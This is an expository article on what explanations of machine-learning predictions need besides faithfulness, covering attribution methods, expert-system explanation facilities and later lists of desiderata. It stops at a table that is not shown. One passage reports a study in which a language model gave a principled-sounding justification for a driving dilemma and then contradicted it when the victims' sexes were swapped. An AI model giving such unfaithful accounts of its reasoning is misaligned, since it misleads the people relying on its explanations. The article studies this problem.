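# What a good explanation of a model's prediction needs besides faithfulness: sufficiency, low computing cost, readable units and usefulness for action

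## Why a faithful explanation can still fail its reader

An explanation of a prediction is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, come from fitting the function to examples. It takes in a list of quantities, called input features, and returns a prediction, such as a diagnosis, a label for a photograph, or a score that a bank uses to decide on a loan. The input features might be the pixels in a photograph, the words in a film review, or details such as income and age in a loan application.

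Some models need no separate explanation because anyone can read the formula. A deep neural network is harder to understand because it passes the input features through many layers of simple operations, each working on the results of the one before. It may give excellent answers for reasons its builders never intended. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes a well-known case in which neural networks beat older methods by a wide margin at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them sooner. Using the model to decide which patients could wait would have put those with asthma in danger, and its accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem.

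Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that they analyse a model after training, without altering it. Their most common output is a set of feature scores, also called attributions, each of which represents how much one input feature contributed to one prediction.

### A loan decision in numbers

Suppose that a bank uses this model:

s = 0.05 × income in thousands + 0.1 × years in job + 0.02 × age − 0.8 × missed payments − 2.4

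The bank approves the loan if s is at least 0. A 25-year-old applicant with an income of 40 thousand, two years in the job and one missed payment gets s = −0.5, so the bank refuses. The average applicant gets s = 1.1. We can explain the refusal by working out what each feature contributed to the gap of 1.6 between this applicant's s and the average applicant's.

| Input feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Feature score |
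|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.05 | 40 | 50 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | −0.3 |
| Age | 0.02 | 25 | 45 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Result | | s = −0.5 | s = 1.1 | sum = −1.6 |

Each score is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, and the four scores add up exactly to the gap.

The average applicant is the baseline here, the reference for measuring each feature's contribution. Some baseline is unavoidable. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For photographs, the paper uses an all-black image as the baseline. If the baseline for the loan is all zeros, the scores become +2.0 for income, +0.2 for years in job, +0.5 for age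 and −0.8 for missed payments. The same modest income, which counted most against the applicant, now counts most in favour. Both lists are arithmetically correct, so a reader who does not know the baseline cannot interpret even the sign of a score.

### Five ways of computing feature scores

The loan model is linear, so each feature adds its own amount regardless of the others' values. In a neural network, a feature's effect depends on the rest of the input, so one multiplication per feature is no longer enough to calculate it. Researchers have proposed many substitutes, and five recur throughout the literature.

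Occlusion removes a feature and measures the change in the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and measured the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball remained visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In the loan model, replacing the applicant's income with the average moves s from −0.5 to 0, so income gets a score of −0.5.

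A gradient measures how steeply the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced maps of these gradients for image networks, computed in one backward pass from the output to the pixels. A current textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still covers them. The loan model's gradients are its weights, which are the same for every applicant. In a network, gradients vary from input to input and can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so none of the increase is attributed to x, the only feature.

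Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplying that average by the difference between input and baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the other half, so the average is 0.5. The difference is 2, which gives the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

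Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit divides the amount it has received among the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each supplied, until the whole amount has reached the input features. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit. For a linear model, the simplest version of the rule gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its value, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* notes. For the loan, these are the same scores as with the zero baseline, and the constant −2.4 is left over.

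Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who have earned it together. The players here are the n input features. Write v(S) for the model's output when the features in a subset S keep their actual values and the baseline replaces the others. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other features and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to a given subset. The first is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i if all n features arrive in random order. For income in the loan model there are eight such subsets; income adds −0.5 to each of them, so the average is −0.5 as well. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive this shortcut for every linear model whose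 features are independent of one another. Independence is a real restriction, since older applicants tend to have been longer in their jobs. If one fills in a missing age with the ages typical of people with the same job history, the scores shift. Lundberg and Lee also show that Shapley values are the only scores of the additive kind with three properties: they add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature count for more.

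With the average applicant as baseline, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all agree on the loan, but they disagree when features interact. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values assign one half to each number, because the minimum rises only when both do. Occlusion assigns 1 to each, because setting either to zero reduces the output to 0, so its scores add up to twice the actual rise. Sundararajan and colleagues fairly call the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values "somewhat subjective", since all three methods correctly measure different things about the same function.

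### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does; older texts often call it fidelity. Plausibility is the degree to which people find the explanation convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made it standard to demand that the two be kept separate, because an explanation can easily have one without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it. If the reason is convincing but unrelated to how the model reached its forecast, the judge is worse off than with an explanation that looks obviously odd.

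Explanations can help people perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning.

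Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they don't already know how the network decides and so can't check an explanation against the answer. In one test, they delete the features with the highest scores and measure how fast the prediction deteriorates. In another, they scramble the model's parameters. If a method still returns the same explanation, it cannot have been describing the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a third test on 18 language models that explained their own answers in words. Other language models had to predict what the explaining model would answer on a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11 to 37 per cent. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, which the paper defines as all five predicting models getting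 the answer wrong after reading the explanation.

One of these failures came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a clear and respectable principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, which contradicts that principle.

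These tests cover different aspects of faithfulness and rest on different assumptions, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation shorter than the model approximates it and must be wrong on some inputs, so it makes sense to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for its intended use.

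### The complete description

A list of every operation a network carried out, in order and with all the numbers, is a perfectly faithful explanation of its prediction. It is also useless to a person, as Camburu remarks of the full chain of functions in a network. The same kind of list explains the loan model very well because it is only one line long. Both lists are equally faithful, but people can understand only the second. Lundberg and Lee conclude more generally that a simple model is its own best explanation, and that a complex model cannot be because people do not understand it.

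An explanation of a large network has to leave things out, and requiring it to be faithful gives little guidance about what to omit. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete model, so they settle for one that is faithful near the input being explained. Even that explanation may be too long to understand. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, they argue, nobody can be expected to grasp why the model made its prediction, even though every weight can be inspected. A standard image network takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so an explanation that scores each pixel contains 50,176 scores.

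Samek and colleagues compared explanation methods by deleting pixels from photographs in the order of their scores. At first, the network's output fell fastest when integrated gradients supplied the scores. By the usual reading of the test, these scores were the most faithful to what the network reacts to. But deleting a tenth of the pixels from a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog cut the network's output by more than half and left the photograph looking almost intact. The method had found pixels to which the network is extremely sensitive but in which a person sees nothing. Integrated gradients also produced the largest heatmap files. For one network, they averaged 5,795 bytes as compressed images, against 1,828 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 698 for occlusion. File size is a crude measure of readability, since a blank heatmap would score best, but the gap shows how much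 more a reader of integrated gradients has to take in.

Explanations in words can also be faithful and still fail their reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a pair of models, one that turns a network's internal activity into text and another that reconstructs the activity from that text. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is a good description, because the two models could in principle learn a private code in which ordinary words stand for arbitrary internal states. The text would then preserve all the information about the activity but be unreadable.

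Faithfulness is still necessary. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but that a faithful one may still be too technical, too opaque or too remote from the user's task to support a decision. The refused applicant has a similar problem, even with a one-line model. The four scores are exact, but they do not show whether fewer facts would have been enough for a refusal, and one score is for age, which the applicant cannot change.

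Even when an explanation describes its model correctly, four questions remain. Would the facts it lists lead to the same prediction whatever the rest of the input was? How much computation does it take? Are its units pixels and internal numbers, or things that people have names for? Can anyone act on it?

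## Lists drawn up for expert systems and scientific explanation

Versions of these four questions are older than deep neural networks. Philosophers of science had long asked what makes an explanation adequate. From the 1970s, the builders of medical advice programs had to answer that question in practice, because they expected doctors to reject a program that could not explain its advice.

### The facts and the listener

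In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set four conditions for a scientific explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the statements that explain it. Those statements must include a general law that the deduction depends on. The statements must have empirical content, so that an observation or experiment could in principle test them. They must also be true.

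An explanation of the loan refusal meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions if we treat the bank's formula as the law, because the refusal follows from the formula, the threshold of 0 and the applicant's four values. A list of every operation in a neural network also meets them, because the conditions concern only how an explanation relates to the facts. They even allow irrelevant facts. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later gave the example of a man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. This outcome follows from two true premises, that he takes the pills and that no man who takes them becomes pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Hempel and Oppenheim worked from logic and from examples in the sciences, and did not study what readers understand.

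Paul Grice started from the listener. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) argues that people who talk to each other assume a shared purpose, and he sorted what they expect of each other into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

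Grice illustrates the maxim of quantity with the example of mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. By this standard, a separate score for every pixel in a photograph is too much information, even if every score is exact. The maxims' weakness is that a programmer can't apply "as much as the purpose requires" until someone has specified the purpose. Grice based the maxims on his own analysis of conversations, many of them invented, so like Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, they don't rest on experiments.

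In *Explaining reasoning*, a survey of explanation in knowledge-based programs, Southwick (1991) distinguishes scientific explanation from the explanation of reasoning that such programs need. If a dog comes in soaking wet, "it is raining" is a scientific explanation because it is a hypothesis that accounts for the observation. An explanation of reasoning describes how a person or program arrived at that hypothesis.

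### Programs that replayed their rules

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and applies them to one case at a time. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, helped doctors choose antibiotics. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking up the rules that would establish it and then trying to establish each condition in those rules the same way. When it reached a fact that only the doctor could supply, it displayed a question.

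The doctor could reply by typing WHY. As Southwick describes, the program then traced the chain up from the question towards the goal behind it, printing the rules along the way. If the doctor typed HOW after a conclusion, the program traced the chain down instead, through the rules that had succeeded. This facility grew out of a debugging aid that printed the current rule in English. The explanations were a by-product of the reasoning, so the facility needed little extra work and its explanations could hardly be unfaithful.

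Explanations that replayed the program's reasoning still disappointed users. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, reports that they followed the layout of the rule base, which often made them hard to understand. They were long-winded, included arithmetic and internal procedures, and repeated any deduction the program had made twice. They gave minute detail to users who wanted a broad overview, and they were not adapted to what the user already knew. Gilbert concludes that a replay may help an engineer debug the rules but has limited value for the typical user.

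A replay doesn't help someone who asks why a conclusion did *not* follow, because it omits the rules that failed to match. The refused applicant's "Why didn't I get the loan?" is such a question. Recording the failed rules as well would not solve the problem. Gilbert points out that there are indefinitely many reasons why something is not the case, and that a user would find nearly all of them irrelevant or contrived, so the program needs a criterion of relevance.

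The most serious fault appeared when William Clancey tried to build a tutoring program on MYCIN's rules. Southwick, who writes that "shallow rules give shallow explanations", describes a rule that bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under seven. Tetracycline discolours young children's teeth, but the rule does not contain this reason. MYCIN could apply the rule without it, so replaying the rules could not produce it.

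Suppose a car-repair program diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. A replay of its reasoning would give the symptom, a spluttering engine, and the rule that a spluttering engine may have a faulty filter. An account of its strategy would add that it checked the fuel system before the other engine systems because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. Southwick's "deep explanation" would be that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. All three can be accurate, but only the last would let a driver judge whether the diagnosis makes sense.

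Southwick proposes judging an explanation by whether the user can act on the system's conclusion or refute it. An explanation fails if it leaves the user content with the conclusion but unable to challenge it. This early demand for actionability comes from a review of existing systems, not an experiment.

It was unclear how often people wanted explanations from a computer. Gilbert reports that in studies of people talking to each other, explanation occurred throughout the conversation. People consulting computers seldom asked for explanations, even in experiments where a hidden human played the computer's part. He suggests that they may not have asked because they did not expect a helpful answer. This is plausible, so the low number of requests may not mean that people didn't want explanations.

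### What the digitalis trace left out

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. Doses only slightly above the effective one are poisonous, so the program reduced the dose for patients who were likely to be unusually sensitive to the drug. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) examined why the program's explanations were so poor.

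One of his examples is a trace, a record of the steps a program carried out. The program asked whether the patient had myxedema, a disorder of an underactive thyroid, and the user confirmed it. The program then added myxedema to one internal list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to the list of reasons for the reduction. Three of these four steps are record-keeping. A doctor needs to know that the patient will get a smaller dose, and the only sign of this in the trace is the number 0.67.

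The WHY command gave no better explanation. When the program requested the patient's calcium level and the doctor typed WHY, it listed its goals: to begin therapy, it had to check sensitivities, and it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It didn't give the medical reason. High calcium increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Digitalis does too, and together they can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmer needed this knowledge to write the code, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to following a recipe, since someone can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

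Programmers could have written the reasons by hand. Swartout calls this canned text and objects that anyone can change the code without changing the text, so the two may not match. The programmer would also have to foresee every question. The alternative was a trace, which matched the program exactly but contained no reasons.

Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it did so. It started with a model of causes, such as the links from high calcium, low potassium and digitalis to increased automaticity, and a set of general principles of treatment. One principle was that if a finding in the patient can cause a danger that the drug can also cause, the patient should get less of the drug. XPLAIN searched the causal model for findings that fit, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a piece of code for each. The record contained the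 steps from the overall goal, through the principle, to the code.

A doctor who typed WHY at the potassium question was now told that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Digitalis also increases automaticity, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. The answer at the calcium question that followed was shorter and pointed out the analogy with potassium. XPLAIN also marked which steps were medical and which were record-keeping, so it could leave the record-keeping out of explanations for doctors.

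Swartout notes in a footnote that he had come to think thyroid function and advanced age should not count as sensitivities, because they slow the body's removal of digitalis rather than make the heart more sensitive to it. The myxedema trace faithfully recorded a step that relied on a questionable classification, and a doctor reading the trace could not have noticed the problem.

The evidence for what users wanted was thin. In the spring of 1979, Swartout tape-recorded medical students and fellows as they used the old program and asked questions, which he answered. He did not formally analyze the transcripts, but he found three kinds of question. Some were about method, such as how the program calculated a target. Others were requests for justification. For example, one user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, which it did because the patient was about to have surgery.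 The third kind was about the meaning of words, such as whether "stable" kidney function could be stably abnormal. The old program could answer only questions about method. XPLAIN could also answer requests for justification, but Swartout did not address questions about words.

### Nine requirements and a study of tutors

Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris worked with Swartout on the Explainable Expert Systems framework, a successor to XPLAIN. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) list nine requirements based on studies of how people explain things and on their own experience building systems.

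| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. The program generates it from the knowledge that it uses to solve problems, not from text written in advance. |
| Knowledge from multiple sources | The system holds definitions, facts about the field, problem-solving knowledge and a record of the run, and picks what each question needs. |
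| Naturalness | Explanations follow the patterns of human discourse, and those in one dialogue form a coherent set. |
| Responsiveness | The system can answer follow-up questions, or explain in another way if the user is not satisfied. |
| Flexibility | The system has several strategies for answering the same question and can present the same information from different perspectives. |
| Sensitivity | The user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the earlier dialogue all influence the explanation. |
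| Extensibility | Builders can easily add new types of question and new strategies for answering them. |
| Portability | Builders can adapt the facility to another subject. |
| Adaptive capabilities | The facility changes its strategies, and learns new ones, from experience with users. |

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is one of nine entries in the list. Most of the others concern explanation as part of a conversation. Extensibility and portability are for the people who build the system. The list omits computing time and gives no threshold for when a system is natural or sensitive enough.

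Moore and Paris illustrate several of the requirements with a program that advised people on improving code in the programming language Lisp. It recommended replacing the command SETQ with the command SETF. The two commands differ in many ways, but the explanation mentioned only that SETF works on a wider range of variables, because that difference mattered for the user's goal of making the code easier to maintain. The explanation also defined "generalized variable", since the term would be new to the user according to the program's record of them. The program drew every statement from its own knowledge and selected which ones to include based on the user's goal and vocabulary.

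Responsiveness had the clearest support, since earlier analyses of advice sessions had shown that people often do not understand an adviser's explanation and then ask follow-up questions. A later study strengthened the evidence for sensitivity. In *What Makes Human Explanations Effective?*, Moore (1993) examined SHERLOCK, a program that trained technicians to find faults in complex electronic equipment. She replaced its explanations with those of human tutors, who exchanged written notes with the students. The data covered 24 sessions with 14 students and three tutors, and included about 232 question-answer pairs.

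The tutors often referred to what they had already explained. When a student made a second poor test for the same reason as the first, the tutor pointed out the connection, while SHERLOCK would have repeated the same comment. The most common question, at 42 per cent of the total, was why the tutor had marked a step as good or bad. The tutor referred to an earlier justification in 27 per cent of the answers to this question. Many of the other answers had no relevant earlier justification. Moore used an algorithm to identify the cases that did have one, and the tutor mentioned it in 73 per cent of them. The study is good evidence of what human tutors do, but finding out whether students learn more from such explanations would require comparing their later performance.

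### Five desiderata and two kinds of cost

William Swartout and Johanna Moore returned to the subject in "Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems" (1993). *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature on explanation, describes their chapter as a retrospective on the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Its five desiderata therefore come mainly from what builders had learnt:

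- Fidelity: the explanation accurately represents what the system does.
- Understandability: the user can follow the explanation, which depends on its vocabulary, its level of detail and how well it suits that user.
- Sufficiency: the system contains enough knowledge to answer the questions that its users have.
- Low construction overhead: providing explanations adds little to the work of building the system, or repays that work elsewhere, for instance by making the system easier to maintain.
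- Efficiency: providing explanations does not slow the system down when it runs.

Sufficiency here is a property of the system's knowledge. MYCIN lacked it because the program contained nothing about teeth, and better wording could not have made up for that. Machine-learning researchers now call a set of input features sufficient if their values fix the prediction. An explanation can be sufficient in this second sense but not in the first. The applicant's four values are enough to fix the bank's refusal, but the formula contains no information about why a missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 points.

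XPLAIN supplied such answers, but its builders had to write down the causal model and the principles before any doctor could use the program. They did this once for each subject, whereas running the program takes computing time at every use. XPLAIN did most of its work before the consultation. It wrote the advice program once, and when a doctor typed WHY, it only had to look up the stored steps.

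The framework that followed XPLAIN required still more design knowledge. Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, wanted builders to record justifications, general problem-solving strategies and the meanings of terms. Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, hoped that the same records would make systems easier to maintain, which could make up for the extra work. Few builders adopted the framework. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998), in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, observe that developers were slow and reluctant to adopt it. Recording the extra knowledge seemed burdensome to people whose main concern was getting the system to reason correctly.

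Barzilay and colleagues contrast this with Rex, short for Reconstructive Explainer, which leaves the expert system unchanged. After the system reaches a conclusion, Rex constructs a separate causal chain from the input data to that conclusion. This saves the system's builders work, but Rex repeats much of the reasoning for each explanation. Unlike a trace, the constructed chain is not guaranteed to be the one the system followed, a risk shared by post-hoc explanations of neural networks.

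### The explainer's goal

A system could satisfy all five desiderata and still have many true, clear statements to choose from. Leake (1991) argues in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* that we cannot say which is the best explanation until we know what the person who wants it intends to do.

His example is a company that went bankrupt through bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough on its own. "Bad management caused the bankruptcy" and "high taxes caused the bankruptcy" are both valid explanations. A local politician who wants to prevent further bankruptcies can lower taxes but has no control over how companies choose their managers, so the tax explanation is the useful one. For someone who owns shares in a company in a low-tax state, the management explanation is more useful. Giving both of them every cause would not work, because any real bankruptcy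 also depends on competitors' products, demand, past reserves, labour relations, bankruptcy law and many other factors.

Some philosophers had already pointed out that the right explanation depends on its purpose. Leake cites Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal road accident, in which a doctor would give the cause of death as bleeding, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake and a town planner as tall shrubs at the bend. Leake adds an account of the information that each purpose requires. He lists nine purposes, including predicting similar events, repairing a bad situation and finding causes that one can control, along with nine properties of causes to check for these purposes. For example, someone repairing a faulty device needs to find a cause that is still present, fixable and unusual for the device.

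Unusual causes also matter to someone who wants to know when to expect a failure. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of a combination of factors, including the design of its booster rockets, the procedure for approving launches, the heat of the flames and the cold weather. Most of these were the same on earlier, successful launches. The cold was unusual, so it explains why this launch failed when the earlier ones did not.

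The same person can need different causes for different purposes. In another of Leake's examples, a company without a trade union lays off a fifth of its workers. The lack of a union may explain why their contracts gave them no protection. Knowing this is useful to a worker who wants to prevent the next round of lay-offs, but of little use to one who wants the company to reverse the present round, because forming a union now is unlikely to achieve that. Similarly, for the loan scores, an applicant who wants to be approved next year should look at income and missed payments, while a regulator who suspects discrimination should look at age.

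Leake built these checks into a program called ACCEPTER, which processed about 20 short news stories and evaluated about 30 explanations of the surprising events in them. A person had to tell the program what the explanation was for. ACCEPTER is evidence that "useful for this goal" can be defined precisely enough to compute, whereas Grice's maxims were not that precise. For the claim that people accept explanations on these grounds, Leake relies on his examples and an appeal to common sense.

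### Rules taken from neural networks

XPLAIN could recover reasons because a human expert had once had them. Training sets a neural network's parameters, so there may be no designer's reason behind any of them. By the early 1990s, researchers were instead trying to extract rules from trained networks, hoping to get explanations like those of an expert system. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed these methods in 1995 and proposed five criteria for comparing them.

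Expressive power is the form of the rules, such as plain if–then statements or rules that allow for degrees of truth. Translucency is how much a method uses the network's internal structure. Some methods derive rules for each internal unit, while others use only the network's inputs and outputs. Portability is whether a method works for ordinary networks or needs a special kind of training. Algorithmic complexity is the computation that the extraction takes, which can grow very fast with the number of inputs. For example, a method that checks every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs must check 1,048,576 cases.

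The remaining criterion, the quality of the rules, has four parts. Accuracy is how often the rules are right about new cases. Fidelity is how closely they reproduce the network's behaviour. Consistency means that retraining the network produces rules that classify new cases in the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Accuracy and fidelity need separate entries because rules that closely match a network can be more or less accurate than it is. Suppose a network predicts whether each of 100 new borrowers will repay and is right about 90. Someone extracts a set of rules that agrees with the network on 95 of the 100, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. The rules are right about 95 borrowers if the five disagreements all fall on the network's mistakes, but only 85 if they all fall on cases it got right. In the first case, the rules predict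 better than the network but misdescribe it on five of its mistakes, where a bank would most want to know what went wrong.

The meaning of fidelity has also shifted. For Moore and Paris, fidelity required the program to generate its explanation from the knowledge it reasoned with. Extracted rules are a second model, so fidelity becomes the rate at which they agree with the original model. This rate is convenient to measure, but two models can agree on every test case and still reach their answers in different ways. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, who arrived at their criteria by comparing published algorithms, also measured comprehensibility. They used the size of a rule set to judge how readable it was, without testing it on readers.

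## Lists drawn up for machine-learning models

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle compared methods that turn a whole network into rules, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) listed four properties they wanted in a method for explaining single predictions. The explanation must be interpretable, so that a reader can see roughly how the inputs relate to the output. It must also have local fidelity, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour for inputs similar to the one in question, even if it fails elsewhere. The method should be model-agnostic, using only the model's inputs and outputs, so that it also works for future models. Users also need a global perspective, because one explained prediction is not enough to decide whether to trust a model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore select a few representative predictions and explain each of them.

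Whether an explanation is interpretable depends on the reader. A machine-learning practitioner may be able to follow a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another), while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features. The explanation may also have to use different units from the model's input features. For example, a text model may work on lists of numbers that encode words, but its explanation should consist of words.

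Ribeiro and colleagues built these demands into a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It looks for the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model, x is the input, and g is a candidate explanation, such as a short weighted sum. The first term, L, measures how far g's outputs are from the model's, and πₓ gives more weight to inputs that are more similar to x. The second term, Ω, measures how complicated g is, for example by counting the features with a non-zero weight. In practice, Ω limits g to at most K features. To find g, LIME removes random words from the text or greys out random patches of the photograph, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits g to the results.

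With a cap of two features, an explanation of the loan refusal might list income and missed payments, which account for 0.9 of the 1.6 gap between the applicant and the average. A higher cap would make the explanation more accurate but harder to read, and the formula does not determine where to set it. The paper suggests that the cap, K, could be as large as the user can handle, but it uses a constant and leaves the choice of K to future work. It does not include short computing time among its requirements, although LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network.

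### The expert-system desiderata return

Samek and colleagues write that, ideally, we would judge an explanation by its usefulness. We would choose the task it should support, then measure how much better people do that task with the explanation than without it. Such experiments are hard to set up, so researchers use general lists of desirable properties instead. For these, the review cites Swartout and Moore's 1993 chapter on expert systems and Tim Miller's 2019 survey of social-science research on explanation.

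Samek and colleagues name three common desiderata: faithfulness/sufficiency, human interpretability, and practical applicability, which includes computational efficiency. Most of Swartout and Moore's five desiderata fit into these with little change. Fidelity has become faithfulness, understandability has become human interpretability, and efficiency and low construction overhead both fall under applicability. Swartout and Moore used sufficiency to describe the system's knowledge, but Samek and colleagues use it to describe the explanation, which should represent the model's local decision structure "comprehensively".

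The pixel-deletion test shows why comprehensiveness is a separate requirement. With integrated gradients, the network's output fell quickly at first and then levelled off, because the scores had not captured the whole pattern that the network was responding to. With occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, the output fell more steadily until no evidence for the correct class remained. The test measures only the effect of removing features, not whether the top-scoring features would be enough on their own to determine the prediction.

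Methods that apply to more models can be slower. Occlusion requires only the model's outputs, so it works even on a model available only through an online service, but it was the slowest of the three methods. Integrated gradients requires the network's gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation requires access to the individual layers and takes more work to program, but it was the fastest by an order of magnitude.

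### From three demands to thirty-six

Other researchers collected demands from the literature instead of selecting a few. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, propose that every explanation method should come with a standard form describing its properties, much like a nutrition label. The form has 36 entries in five groups:

- Functional requirements describe what the method can explain, such as which kinds of model and data, and how much computation it takes.
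- Operational requirements describe how people use it, including the background knowledge they need.
- Usability requirements describe the explanation from the reader's side, including its truthfulness, brevity and actionability.
- Safety requirements concern privacy, security and the stability of the explanations.
- Validation requirements record how the developers tested the method, with user studies or synthetic experiments.

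Sokol and Flach link four of the usability entries to Grice's maxims. Quality corresponds to truthfulness, quantity to brevity, relation to tailoring the explanation to the individual reader, and manner to stating clearly when the explanation holds. Sokol and Flach also add details that Grice did not consider. For example, if an applicant has three loans and repaying any one would lead to approval, people find it more natural for the explanation to cite the most recent loan.

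The safety group includes an objection to explaining too much. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change to the input would have changed the decision. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that an income of 50 thousand would have been enough. This reveals a point exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal. If outsiders know that the model is linear and uses these four features, four such points are generally enough to reconstruct the whole boundary. Sokol and Flach suggest giving vaguer advice, such as "slightly more", to protect the model. The applicant would then not know how much more income to aim for.

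They acknowledge that some entries overlap, that many can't be satisfied together, and that the importance of each depends on the application. They also claim that such a form could have prevented some problems that later studies found in LIME, including explanations that change from one run to the next. This is plausible, since the form has an entry for stability, but they did not compare developers who used the form with developers who didn't.

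Nauta and colleagues proposed a list of twelve properties in 2023. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes the list's three groups. Six properties concern the explanation's content (correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity), three concern its presentation (compactness, composition and confidence), and three concern the user (context, coherence and controllability).

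Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers, looking for ways to measure explanations automatically. They found 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, combined the metrics into 41 groups, and assigned the groups to seven desiderata of their own. Two of these are parsimony (the explanation is concise) and plausibility (it fits human expectations). The other five are technical: coverage (the method produces an explanation for every case), fidelity, continuity (similar cases get similar explanations), consistency (repeated runs agree) and efficiency.

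The table shows how these lists name six of the demands. A dash means that the list has no separate entry.

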